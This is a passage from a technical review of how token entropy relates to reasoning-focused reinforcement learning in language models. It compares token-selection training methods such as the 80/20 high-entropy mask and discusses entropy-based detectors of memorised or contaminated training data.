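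Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer. The procedure kept equations and dropped pronouns early. Small models trained on the shortened texts did better than those trained on texts cut to the same length uniformly or by surprisal. Singh and Hakkani-Tür caution that their ranking of tokens isn't a causal explanation of how the model reasons.

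### Reading a text and writing it

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the view that high-entropy tokens are decision points, because a token can matter a great deal when the model writes it and very little afterwards. For example, if a model could use either of two methods and writes "Substituting", that choice may determine whether it solves the problem, but the word adds little once the substitution is on the page.

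Some evidence suggests that writing and reading differ in this way. Garcia found that models settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases while writing, whereas models reading a finished solution tended to follow whatever answer it stated. Macar and colleagues likewise saw much larger effects when a model generated a changed sentence itself than when they inserted one into its text.

This defence works for Wang and colleagues, whose claim is about choices during generation, but not for the argument that low-entropy steps are safe to delete, which is about the finished text. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that anyone who calls tokens important should say whether the model is meant to learn from them, answer from them or attend to them. Deleting tokens and asking for an answer tests only their use in answering.

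## Training experiments that update only some tokens

A token that adds nothing to a finished solution may still be the best one to train on. Researchers test this by changing which tokens a model learns from during RLVR and comparing the accuracy of the trained models. In the best-known experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it did at least as well overall as a model trained on all of them.

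### How the 80/20 method works

The method is a small change to DAPO, the variant of GRPO with a raised clipping limit of 28%. DAPO also skips questions where all attempts succeed or all fail. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each of 512 questions, and an automatic check scores them.
2. The software divides this batch into 16 smaller ones and updates the model once on each.
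3. Before each update, it computes the entropy at every position using the current model, which may already differ a little from the version that wrote the text.
4. It finds the entropy value that separates the top 20% of positions in the small batch from the rest.
5. It multiplies the training signal by zero at all positions below that value, and updates the model on what remains.

The other 80% of tokens stay in the model's input. Their probabilities can also change, because every position shares the same weights.

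The cutoff applies to a whole batch, so uncertain attempts contribute more than a fifth of their tokens and confident ones contribute less. Failed attempts tend to have higher entropy, so the mask probably gives them extra weight. Jin and colleagues found that training on failed attempts keeps entropy high, so the mask could keep entropy high through this extra weight, whether or not it selects the tokens where the model makes decisions.

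### Results by model size

Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 maths problems. They then sampled 16 answers to every question in six maths benchmarks. The table shows accuracy after training on all tokens and after training on only the 20% with the highest entropy.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain averaged over six benchmarks | Tokens per answer, AIME 2025 |
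|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.83% → 63.54% (+7.71) | 45.63% → 56.67% (+11.04) | +4.10 | 9,037 → 11,842 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.21% → 50.42% (+5.21) | 38.13% → 42.92% (+4.79) | +2.99 | 7,057 → 12,060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.33% → 34.58% (+1.25) | 25.42% → 26.25% (+0.83) | +0.53 | 5,916 → 8,120 |

Most of the gain is on the hardest problems. The 32B model improved by only 0.52 points on MATH-500 and 0.12 on Minerva, another maths benchmark. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the gain of 11.04 points amounts to solving just over three more questions.

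Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave much lower accuracy and average entropy than training on all tokens. Training it on the highest-entropy 10%, 20% or 50% gave similar accuracy. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. The 32B model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when its maths training had used the top 10% or 20% of tokens rather than all tokens.

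Wang and colleagues propose that the mask helps the model explore. Average entropy was higher during most of training with the top 20% of tokens than with 10%, 50% or 100%. They suggest that the 8B model is too small to benefit from extra exploration. But higher entropy doesn't reliably go with higher accuracy. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, close to zero on the 2025 AIME and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench.

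### Run-to-run variation, length and model family

Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each model and method. Sampling 16 answers per question measures one trained model more precisely, but a second training run could still turn out differently, by an amount that depends a lot on the setup. When Liu and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on a 2-billion-parameter model with five different samples of training problems, average accuracy ranged from 24.7% to 34.7%. Average accuracy varied by only about half a point in repeated runs of Qwen3-8B by Li and colleagues, who studied attention entropy. Wang and colleagues trained for much longer than Liu and colleagues and on far more problems, so their runs are probably closer to the stable end of this range. The gains at 14B and 32B are also consistent in direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

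Answer length is a more serious rival explanation. The masked models wrote longer answers at every size, and longer reasoning can help by itself. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the 32B model, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.54% to 68.12%. But length alone can't explain the gains. On the 2025 AIME, the 14B model's answers became 71% longer and its accuracy rose by 4.79 points, while the 32B model's answers became only 31% longer and its accuracy rose by 11.04 points. Separating the effect of masking from that of length would require a comparison with an unmasked model that writes equally long answers.

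The evidence outside the Qwen family is thin. Llama-3.1-8B got only about 1% of the training problems right and soon began repeating words. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then applied RLVR with the remaining problems. Training with the mask still beat training on all tokens, but both versions did poorly on the AIME, and Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

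### Training on a random fifth of the tokens

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a random 20% of tokens and got almost the same average accuracy as with all of them, 42.60% compared with 43.55%. This makes sense because a random sample of tokens gives a noisier version of the full update that points in roughly the same direction. A method that ignores 80% of tokens without losing accuracy therefore has to beat random selection before its success is evidence about the tokens it selects.

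Li and colleagues also compared masks in a second set of runs, with different training data and a different number of steps. This time they included a mask based on the top 20% of tokens by entropy.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83% | 71.80% | 34.39% |
| Random 20% | 8.12% | 70.91% | 33.70% |
| Top 20% by token entropy | 1.84% | 74.41% | 34.35% |

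The averages differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, which agrees with the tiny overall gain that Wang and colleagues found for the same model. However, the entropy mask did worst on the AIME, where they saw their largest gains.

Training on only the bottom 80% of tokens by entropy failed, so high- and low-entropy tokens still aren't interchangeable. Part of the reason may be that updates are larger where the probability is more evenly split. For example, 100 tokens that roughly match the entropies Wang and colleagues measured could include 20 at positions split 60/40, 30 at 90/10 and 50 at 99.9/0.1. The average update factors are 0.48, 0.18 and 0.002, so the top 20 tokens receive about 64% of the total update. The direction of the updates matters too, because in successful attempts, training on low-entropy tokens mostly makes likely tokens even likelier, which lowers entropy.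 The bottom-80% run may therefore have failed because entropy collapsed rather than because it left out the decisions.

A training gain shows that a mask helps optimisation in a particular setup, but not that the selected tokens are decisions. A solution can contain only a few large forks on average, so almost none of the tokens that the mask trains on are large forks. Those few forks could still produce the whole gain, but so could the extra weight on failed attempts, the longer answers or the higher entropy. A direct test would train one model on forking points found by resampling and another on equally uncertain positions that don't affect the answer.

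### Damping tokens with low probability

Wang and colleagues recommend training on uncertain positions. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving less weight to unlikely tokens. These recommendations seem to conflict, because unlikely tokens mostly appear at uncertain positions.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a token's gradients throughout the network scale roughly with 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, just as the update to the token's score does. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles. When they updated only on tokens with a probability below 25%, the probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more than when they trained on those likely tokens directly. In the ordinary update, likely tokens with a positive advantage became more likely slightly less than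 half the time, even though a positive advantage is meant to raise a token's probability. The large updates from unlikely tokens seem to outweigh the small ones from likely tokens.

One remedy multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a token with a probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.55, and one with 90% gets 0.95. Another remedy, called Lopti, keeps every token but updates the model in two passes, first on tokens with a probability of 50% or less and then on the rest, so that the second pass can correct side effects of the first. On the logic puzzles, reweighting improved the results of a 3-billion-parameter model by 35.9% over GRPO, Lopti improved them by 38.5%, and the two together improved them by 46.2%.

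The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because both reduce the influence of unlikely tokens at positions where the model is confident. Entropy describes a position, while probability describes the token drawn there. Where two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the 80/20 mask keeps whichever one the model wrote, and both are fairly likely. Where the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the mask drops even the rare token, whose influence Yang and colleagues want to reduce.

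### How old the text is when the model learns from it

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) offers another explanation for the disagreement. Yang and colleagues updated the model twice on each batch of attempts, while Wang and colleagues updated it 16 times. Each update moves the model further from the version that generated the text. Training on text from the current model is called on-policy, and training on text from an earlier version is called off-policy.

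Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. A token drops out of the update when this ratio rises above an upper limit in a successful attempt or falls below a lower limit in a failed one. At the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping removes nothing. The ratios spread out after more updates, much faster for unlikely tokens.

Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's score by 0.3. If its probability was 1%, it is now 1.35%, and the ratio of 1.35 exceeds a limit of 1.28, so the token no longer contributes to the update in a successful attempt. If its probability was 90%, it is now 92.4%, and the token still contributes because the ratio is only 1.03. The variance of the ratio is approximately proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, so it is about 81 times as large for a token with a probability of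 10% as for one with 90%. *Key Factors* fitted this relation to measured ratios and found an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14.

When a model trains on text it has just generated, unlikely tokens dominate the update because they have the largest gradients. When the text comes from an earlier version of the model, clipping removes many of those tokens and likely tokens dominate instead. *Key Factors* confirmed this reversal by measuring gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. On this account, damping unlikely tokens helped Yang and colleagues because those tokens were dominating the update, while in Wang and colleagues' runs clipping had already removed the most volatile ones.

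The reversal seems well supported, but it may not fully explain why both methods succeeded. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *Key Factors* did not run each method with both 2 and 16 updates per batch. Its formula for the average gradient also assumes a particular distribution of the ratios and a simple link between advantage and changes in probability.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the 80/20 mask both on-policy and with eight updates per batch, which provides a partial test. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

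| Model and training | GRPO | Raised clipping limit | 80/20 mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, eight updates per batch | 51.13% | 56.16% | 55.88% |
| Qwen3-14B, on-policy | 57.43% | not tested | 57.51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, eight updates per batch | 47.29% | 51.48% | 51.49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, on-policy | 48.56% | not tested | 50.73% |

When training is on-policy, the mask's advantage over GRPO shrinks from 4.75 to 0.08 points for the 14B model and from 4.20 to 2.17 points for the 32B model. Much of the mask's benefit may therefore come from limiting the harm of training on text generated by earlier versions of the model. For the 14B model, switching to on-policy training helped more than adding the mask did.

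The raised clipping limit is an even simpler explanation. With eight updates per batch, it did as well by itself as the 80/20 mask. Huang and colleagues used the settings published with each method, which for the 80/20 mask include the raised limit. If they kept it, the mask itself added nothing in this comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both versions had the raised limit and the mask still added 2.99 points at 14B.

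Answer length could explain the difference. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training, while Wang and colleagues' masked 14B model averaged about 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME problems. If the mask helps by encouraging longer reasoning, a short limit would remove most of its benefit. The scores are also the best each method reached during training, so small differences are hard to interpret.

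### Protecting some unlikely tokens

Huang and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own method, Lp-Reg, which protects some unlikely tokens. They argue that words such as "wait" and "perhaps" can start a useful new line of reasoning even when their probability is low. Under GRPO, every failed attempt that contains such a word makes the word less likely. As training goes on, the model tends to write "wait" only where that word is already nearly certain, and it no longer leads to a different line of reasoning.

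Lp-Reg adds a penalty that resists this loss. It applies only to a token that meets three conditions: its probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the 32B model), it comes from an attempt with a negative advantage, and its probability is more than 2% of the most likely token's probability at the same position. The last condition filters out tokens that are probably noise. For example, where the most likely token has a probability of 50%, Lp-Reg can protect only tokens with a probability above 1%.

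With on-policy training, Lp-Reg reached 60.17% for the 14B model, 2.66 points above the 80/20 mask, and 52.54% for the 32B model, 1.81 points above it. With eight updates per batch, it scored 1.20 points above the mask at 14B and 0.89 points below it at 32B. Without the noise filter, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed.

Huang and colleagues also applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of the lowest probability. Accuracy did not improve, and entropy rose briefly and then collapsed. "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the least likely tokens, while line breaks and terms such as "sqrt" and "times" dominated the high-entropy group. Wang and colleagues' list of high-entropy words looks quite different, but it ranks words by their average entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at which tokens filled the top 1% of positions.

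Lp-Reg and the methods of Yang and colleagues aren't direct opposites. Yang and colleagues reduce the influence of unlikely tokens on the shared weights, in both successful and failed attempts. Lp-Reg stops a small number of those tokens from disappearing. Reducing a token's influence in a failed attempt also protects it somewhat, because training then lowers its probability less.

### Relative surprisal

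Several newer methods replace entropy with another score. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine entropy with the probability of the token the model actually wrote. Their relative surprisal index is

RSI = 1 − surprisal / entropy

The index is zero when a token is as surprising as the average draw at that position, close to 1 when the token was almost certain, and strongly negative when it was much more surprising than average. The method trains only on tokens whose index falls within a fixed interval, such as −6 to 0.9.

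At a 90/10 position, the likelier token has an index of 0.68 and the rarer one −6.08, so this interval keeps the first and narrowly excludes the second. At a 99/1 position, the indices are 0.82 and −81. The method therefore still trains on many tokens that the 80/20 mask drops, namely those at confident positions where the model wrote the expected token.

Lv and colleagues improved average accuracy on six sets of competition problems by 2.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used one random seed and a different upper limit of the interval for each model size. When all three models used the same interval, −6 to 0.9, the gains were 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 points. The larger gains therefore depend on choosing the right interval for each model, and Lv and colleagues compared intervals on the same problems they used for testing.

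### Distributional deviation

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, instead look for positions where the next-token distribution is unusual. At each position they average the distributions from all attempts at the same question, then use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each attempt's distribution is from that average. They train on the 10% of tokens with the highest divergence. About half of these tokens have high entropy and half have low entropy.

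This method beat GRPO by 1.6 to 4.4 points on average over seven benchmarks. It is less clear that the method finds what Feng and colleagues call "critical branching points". The attempts soon use different words, so the 500th token of one has no particular relation to the 500th of another. A confident prediction in the middle of a calculation can look unusual just because the other attempts are on a different sentence at that position.

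Training on the remaining 90% of tokens also worked fairly well. On grade-school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.23% when trained on the selected 10%, 60.62% when trained on the remaining 90%, and 57.45% with ordinary GRPO, which trains on all tokens. But GRPO scored 61.51% on the same benchmark in the study's main comparison, so it is uncertain whether training on the remaining tokens was better or worse than training on all of them.

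### Entropy selection in smaller models

Lv et al. and Feng et al. both tested the 80/20 mask as a baseline. Their results and those of Li et al. give seven comparisons on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each row gives the average accuracy over that study's benchmarks, so only the difference is comparable between studies. The figures from Feng et al. also include the chance of getting at least one of four answers right.

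| Study | Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.39% | 34.35% | −0.04 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05% | 29.88% | +0.83 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53% | 17.86% | −0.67 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15% | 11.64% | −0.51 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.28% | 45.41% | −0.87 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.05% | 24.84% | −0.21 |
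| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.75% | 12.32% | −2.43 |

The mask did worse than training on all tokens in six of seven cases, though mostly by less than a point. Feng and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, which makes their results more reliable than those from a single run. But their baseline was weak, because GRPO left the 7B model slightly below its accuracy before training (46.52%).

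These results are consistent with the large gains at 14B and 32B and with Wang and colleagues' finding that the benefit grows with model size. Answer length may again be a factor too. Lv and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and the masked models wrote slightly shorter answers on average than the GRPO models. Separating the effects of size and length would require testing a large model with a strict length limit or a small one with a generous limit.

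### Margin and attention entropy

Liu and colleagues keep every token but weight each one by its margin, the gap between the two most likely tokens. A margin of 0.9 or more gives a score of 0, a margin of 0.3 or less gives a score of 1, and the score changes linearly in between. A token with a score of 1 gets four times the weight of a token with a score of 0 in a successful attempt, and a quarter of the weight in a failed one. The method then rescales the weights so that each attempt's average advantage stays the same.

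For example, margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 give scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a successful attempt of only these three tokens, their shares of the advantage are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71. In a failed attempt the order reverses, so the token the model was most confident in gets most of the penalty, and the model keeps more of its tendency to try alternatives where the margin is small.

Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 29.40% to 35.95% for MiniCPM5-2B (95% interval for the gain, 4.1 to 9.0 points) and from 23.04% to 27.79% for Qwen3-4B. The method had higher accuracy in all eight pairs of runs. But average answer length also rose, from 1,208 to 3,275 tokens for MiniCPM5-2B and from 1,621 to 3,697 for Qwen3-4B. Across runs, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.87 for MiniCPM5-2B and 0.97 for Qwen3-4B. The two largest gains were in pairs where the GRPO model wrote especially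 short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens.

Liu and colleagues state that they can't separate the effects of length and token choice. They also did not test an entropy-based score or random scores with the same weighting. Their results are strong evidence that the whole procedure beats one short GRPO recipe, but not that the margin identifies important tokens.

The next table compares how three of the methods and the 80/20 mask treat individual tokens. It uses α = 0.5 for the reweighting by Yang and colleagues, the interval from −6 to 0.9 for relative surprisal, and the margin weight before rescaling in a successful attempt.

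| Token written | 80/20 mask | Weight by probability | Relative surprisal | Weight by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% token at a 60/40 position | kept | 0.80 | kept | 4.0 |
| The 40% token at a 60/40 position | kept | 0.70 | kept | 4.0 |
| The 10% token at a 90/10 position | dropped | 0.55 | dropped | 1.3 |
| The 99% token at a 99/1 position | dropped | 0.995 | kept | 1.0 |
| The 1% token at a 99/1 position | dropped | 0.505 | dropped | 1.0 |

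All four methods train on tokens at positions where the model is uncertain, and none gives extra weight to an unlikely token at a position where the model is confident. The methods differ most in how they treat likely tokens at confident positions, which are by far the most common kind of token.

Attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text, leads to a different choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues trained on the 20% of tokens in each answer with the lowest attention entropy, training was stable but accuracy reached only 31.72%, compared with 34.39% for all tokens. When they trained on the 20% with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs failed, producing very short answers or incoherent reasoning. The other three runs averaged 12.31% on the AIME, about twice the score with all tokens, but this average is a poor estimate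 of the method's performance because it excludes the failed runs.

Keeping every token and gradually changing how much each one counted worked better than leaving most of them out. Tokens with low attention entropy counted more at first, and the weight then shifted to those with high attention entropy. Average accuracy was between 37.15% and 37.40%, depending on the layer used to measure attention.

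### Runaway entropy and null results

Feng and colleagues warn that training only on high-entropy tokens can make entropy explode, so that the model explores aimlessly and stops reasoning coherently. Their theoretical argument is about unlikely tokens. Raising the score of a token whose probability is below Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities at that position, spreads the distribution out. At a 90/10 position that threshold is 0.82, so raising the rare token's score increases the spread, while raising the common token's score reduces it. The 80/20 mask, however, selects high-entropy positions and keeps both likely and unlikely tokens there, so it doesn't necessarily make entropy explode.

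Clipping and the number of updates per batch also affect whether entropy rises. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, entropy fell faster with a clipping limit of 20% and rose faster with a limit of 28%. Wang and colleagues used the 28% limit and 16 updates per batch, which favour rising entropy, but they report that the mask made the 32B model's training more stable.

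Raising entropy at every token is more clearly harmful. When Huang and colleagues rewarded entropy this way in on-policy GRPO, average accuracy fell from 57.43% to 50.40% for the 14B model and from 48.56% to 23.32% for the 32B model. The reward made irrelevant words more likely along with useful alternatives. The harm depends on the size of the reward, since Jin and colleagues used an adjustable reward to keep entropy near its starting level and did not lose accuracy.

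Papamichalis and Ruane report two null results from preregistered training interventions. They first trained Qwen models with half a billion parameters using GRPO, in six runs of 300 to 400 steps, to see which kinds of token accounted for the fall in entropy. Entropy fell by only 0.05 nats on average, with an uncertainty of 0.03, so there was almost no decrease to attribute to any kind of token.

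They then compared three versions of training. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was 39.6% without any reward for entropy, 43.2% with a reward for total entropy, and 38.0% with a reward for entropy among content tokens only. The uncertainties ranged from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and no two versions differed significantly.

These experiments changed a reward and not the set of tokens used in the update, so they don't test the 80/20 mask. They were also unlikely to show a difference, because the models solved only 3% to 9% of problems on a single attempt. At a success rate of 5%, all eight attempts in a group fail about two thirds of the time, and then every advantage is zero whichever tokens the method selects. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest repeating the comparison with five runs of each version and models that succeed more than 30% of the time.

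## Entropy as a sign of memorised training data

Like reinforcement learning, pretraining lowers entropy. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and each update makes the actual next token more likely. If a passage occurs often enough, the model can learn to continue it word for word. It then gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so token entropy is close to zero.

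Researchers would like to work out from a model's predictions which text it trained on. This matters for copyright and privacy. It also matters for evaluation, because training on a benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination, can raise a model's score without making it more capable.

Low entropy alone doesn't prove memorisation, though. About half of the reasoning tokens that Wang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B had almost no entropy. A model can be just as certain about the end of a half-written word, a closing bracket in code or the standard wording of a software licence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having seen the whole sequence.

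In one test in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), 82.3% of the outputs that the open model OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt looked like code. The study's score for the model's tendency to reproduce at least 50 tokens of training data fell from 0.82 to 0.58 when it counted only natural language.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest comparing the model with one trained on the same data minus the passage. Suppose the average surprisal on the passage never falls below 0.50 nats per token for the model trained without it, but reaches 0.10 for the model trained with it. The memorisation score is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.8. If the passage is a list of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the two models should predict it about equally well, which gives a score near zero.

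A fixed surprisal cutoff can give quite different results from another measure of memorisation. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequency. With a cutoff of 0.2 for the average surprisal, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. Their own measure reversed the order, because the model could predict much of the frequent string from patterns that string shared with others. However, retraining a large model without each suspect passage would take far too much computation, so most detectors rely on signals that are easier to compute.

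### Entropy at the start of a memorised passage

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured entropy around the point where a model starts to recite. They gave Pythia models, an older open family with up to 12 billion parameters, 32 tokens from passages in the training data and had them continue by choosing the most likely token at each step. Averaged over 10,000 sentences, entropy dropped where the continuation began if the model went on to reproduce the passage and rose if it didn't. The drop was smaller in larger models, while the rise stayed about the same.

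The switch from given to generated text can't explain why entropy moved in opposite directions in the two groups, because it happens at the same position in both. Token frequency might explain part of the difference, since the memorised continuations began with tokens slightly more common than the preceding token, while the unmemorised ones began with much rarer tokens.

Averages also don't show how well entropy would classify a single passage. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which tokens a model had memorised, using the model's internal representations along with statistics such as entropy. It labelled 77% to 82% of tokens correctly, but it labelled every token correctly in at most 11% of sequences. Because the network used several inputs, these figures don't isolate entropy's contribution.

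In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found that a sustained rise in token entropy can precede a memorised passage, so entropy isn't always low just before one.

### Min-K% and its relatives

Someone who already has a passage can use surprisal instead of entropy to check whether a model was trained on it. Unlike entropy, surprisal is high where the model assigns most of its probability to a different word from the one in the passage.

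The simplest such detector uses the average surprisal of the whole text, usually in the form of perplexity, which is e raised to that average. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% Prob, a detector whose score is the average log-probability of only the k% least likely tokens. They set k to 20. They hypothesised that unseen text tends to contain a few words with very low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer of them.

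Suppose two ten-token sentences both have an average surprisal of about 0.5 nats. In the first, every token has a probability of 61%. In the second, eight tokens have a probability of 95% and two have 10%. The sentences have nearly the same perplexity, but Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the two least likely tokens in each, which gives −0.49 for the first and −2.30 for the second. The first sentence is therefore more likely to come from the training data.

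Shi and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia pages about events, using old pages as examples of training data and pages created after the start of 2023 as unseen text. The average AUROC over five models was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. Detection worked better with larger models and longer texts. In a test on excerpts from books, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for perplexity.

A weakness of both tests is that the unseen texts are newer than the others. An older model assigns low probability to new names and events whether or not it memorised the old pages, so a detector can do well by recognising recent text. *Entropy-Memorization Law* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers dispute how well detection on single texts works in realistic conditions. It cites a finding by Maini and colleagues that the success of such detection falls to chance as the training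 set grows.

A later version, Min-K%++, takes entropy into account. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets out, it scores each token by

(log p − μ) / σ

where p is the token's probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability at that position. The mean is minus the token entropy, so the numerator is entropy minus surprisal. The relative surprisal index that Lv and colleagues use to choose training tokens has the same difference on top but divides it by entropy.

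With this correction, tokens with the same probability can get opposite scores. A token with a probability of 10% scores −3.0 if the only alternative has 90%, but +3.0 if there are eighteen alternatives with 5% each, because it is then the most likely token. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), Min-K%++ is based on the idea that training text lies near local peaks in the model's likelihood. *Gap-K%* measures how far tokens fall short of the model's top prediction.

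### The entropy of the text itself

Some research on memorisation uses "entropy" for a property of the training data rather than of a model's predictions. By this measure, a text that alternates between two words has an entropy of 0.693 nats per token, because each word makes up half of it, and a text of 50 different tokens has an entropy of 3.91. A model that has memorised both texts perfectly would have a token entropy of zero on each.

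In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this data entropy predicts how well a model reproduces a text. They gave models 100 tokens from a training text, let them write the next 50, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the result into the original. For individual texts, the correlation between data entropy and the number of these edits was only about 0.6.

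They then pooled all texts with the same number of edits and computed one entropy for each pool. The correlation rose to 0.972 for OLMo-1B, 0.956 for OpenLlama-13B, 0.945 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.921 for the smallest Pythia model. For OLMo-2-7B, the fitted line runs from about 2.6 nats at zero edits to 7.5 at fifty.

These correlations are calculated across about fifty pools rather than hundreds of thousands of individual texts, and pooling hides the variation that makes predictions for single texts unreliable. Pool size could also affect the correlations, because entropy estimates from small pools tend to be too low. The zlib compressibility of each pool, another measure of repetitiveness, had a correlation of only −0.264 for OLMo-2-7B. In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues report that the point for zero edits lies well off the line for both models, so the relation fits worst for perfectly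 memorised text.

The line's slope and intercept may still help identify training data. They differed between training and test sets, and simple cutoffs on them classified all four combinations of model and dataset correctly, but four cases are too few to establish an error rate.

Memorisation may depend more on what follows a particular phrase in the training data than on how varied the text is overall. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorisation is less likely when the same opening has many different continuations. For example, "The Lord is my" is nearly always followed by "shepherd", while "She opened the" can be followed by many different words. A model that had only learned the typical continuation of "The Lord is my" would also have low token entropy there, which again makes memorisation hard to tell from ordinary prediction.

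### Experiments with random strings

Random strings avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn beyond how often each letter occurs. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models on strings of up to 1,024 letters, drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters.

In roughly the first eight training passes over the string, Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B learned which letters occurred but not their order, so token entropy rose to its maximum, which is 3.26 nats for 26 equally likely letters. The models then memorised which letter came at each position, and entropy fell towards zero. High entropy therefore doesn't show that a model has never seen a text.

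The strings with higher data entropy were easier to memorise. Models first learned the strings drawn from alphabets of 13 and 26 letters, while Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not fully memorised those drawn from two or four letters after 100 passes. To check that alphabet size wasn't responsible, Speicher and colleagues kept all 26 letters but lowered the entropy by making "a" more common, and they found the same pattern.

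Álvarez Lucendo offers an explanation in the master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, arguing that the speed of memorisation depends on how hard it is to tell one context from another. In a random string of 1,024 letters from a two-letter alphabet, each three-letter sequence occurs about 128 times and is not always followed by the same letter. With 26 letters, most three-letter sequences in the string occur only once, so three letters are usually enough to identify the position.

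This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that models reproduce low-entropy text better, but the two measurements differ. Huang and colleagues counted edits, which gives a model credit for correct guesses. A model that has memorised nothing can still guess half the letters in a string that uses only two different letters, and Speicher and colleagues found that models did predict low-entropy strings better at this early stage. The relation that Huang and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect how predictable the text is, rather than how much of it the model has memorised.

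### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Detectors such as Min-K% rely on training making a text more likely. RLVR doesn't do this directly, because the model trains on its own attempts. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of contamination that would still work after RLVR. They found low entropy unreliable because reinforcement learning also lowers entropy on problems the model hasn't trained on.

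Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave its usual line of reasoning:

1. The model solves the problem, always writing the likeliest token, and the software records the entropy at each position.
2. The model receives the problem again together with its first solution, and an instruction to solve it differently. The software records the entropies of this second solution.
3. The software pads the shorter sequence with zeros, computes the cosine similarity of the two sequences and multiplies it by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one.

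A high score suggests that the model trained on the problem. For example, if the entropies are (0, 1.0, 0, 0.5) in the first solution and (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) in the second, the cosine similarity is 0.98. Multiplying by 4/5 gives a score of 0.79.

The score compares entropies position by position, so a small shift can change it a lot. If the second solution were identical to the first except for one extra, fully predictable word at the start, its entropies would be (0, 0, 1.0, 0, 0.5) and the score would be zero. Real solutions are much longer, and their scores wouldn't usually fall to zero, but the score can still miss a solution that follows the same reasoning with slightly different wording.

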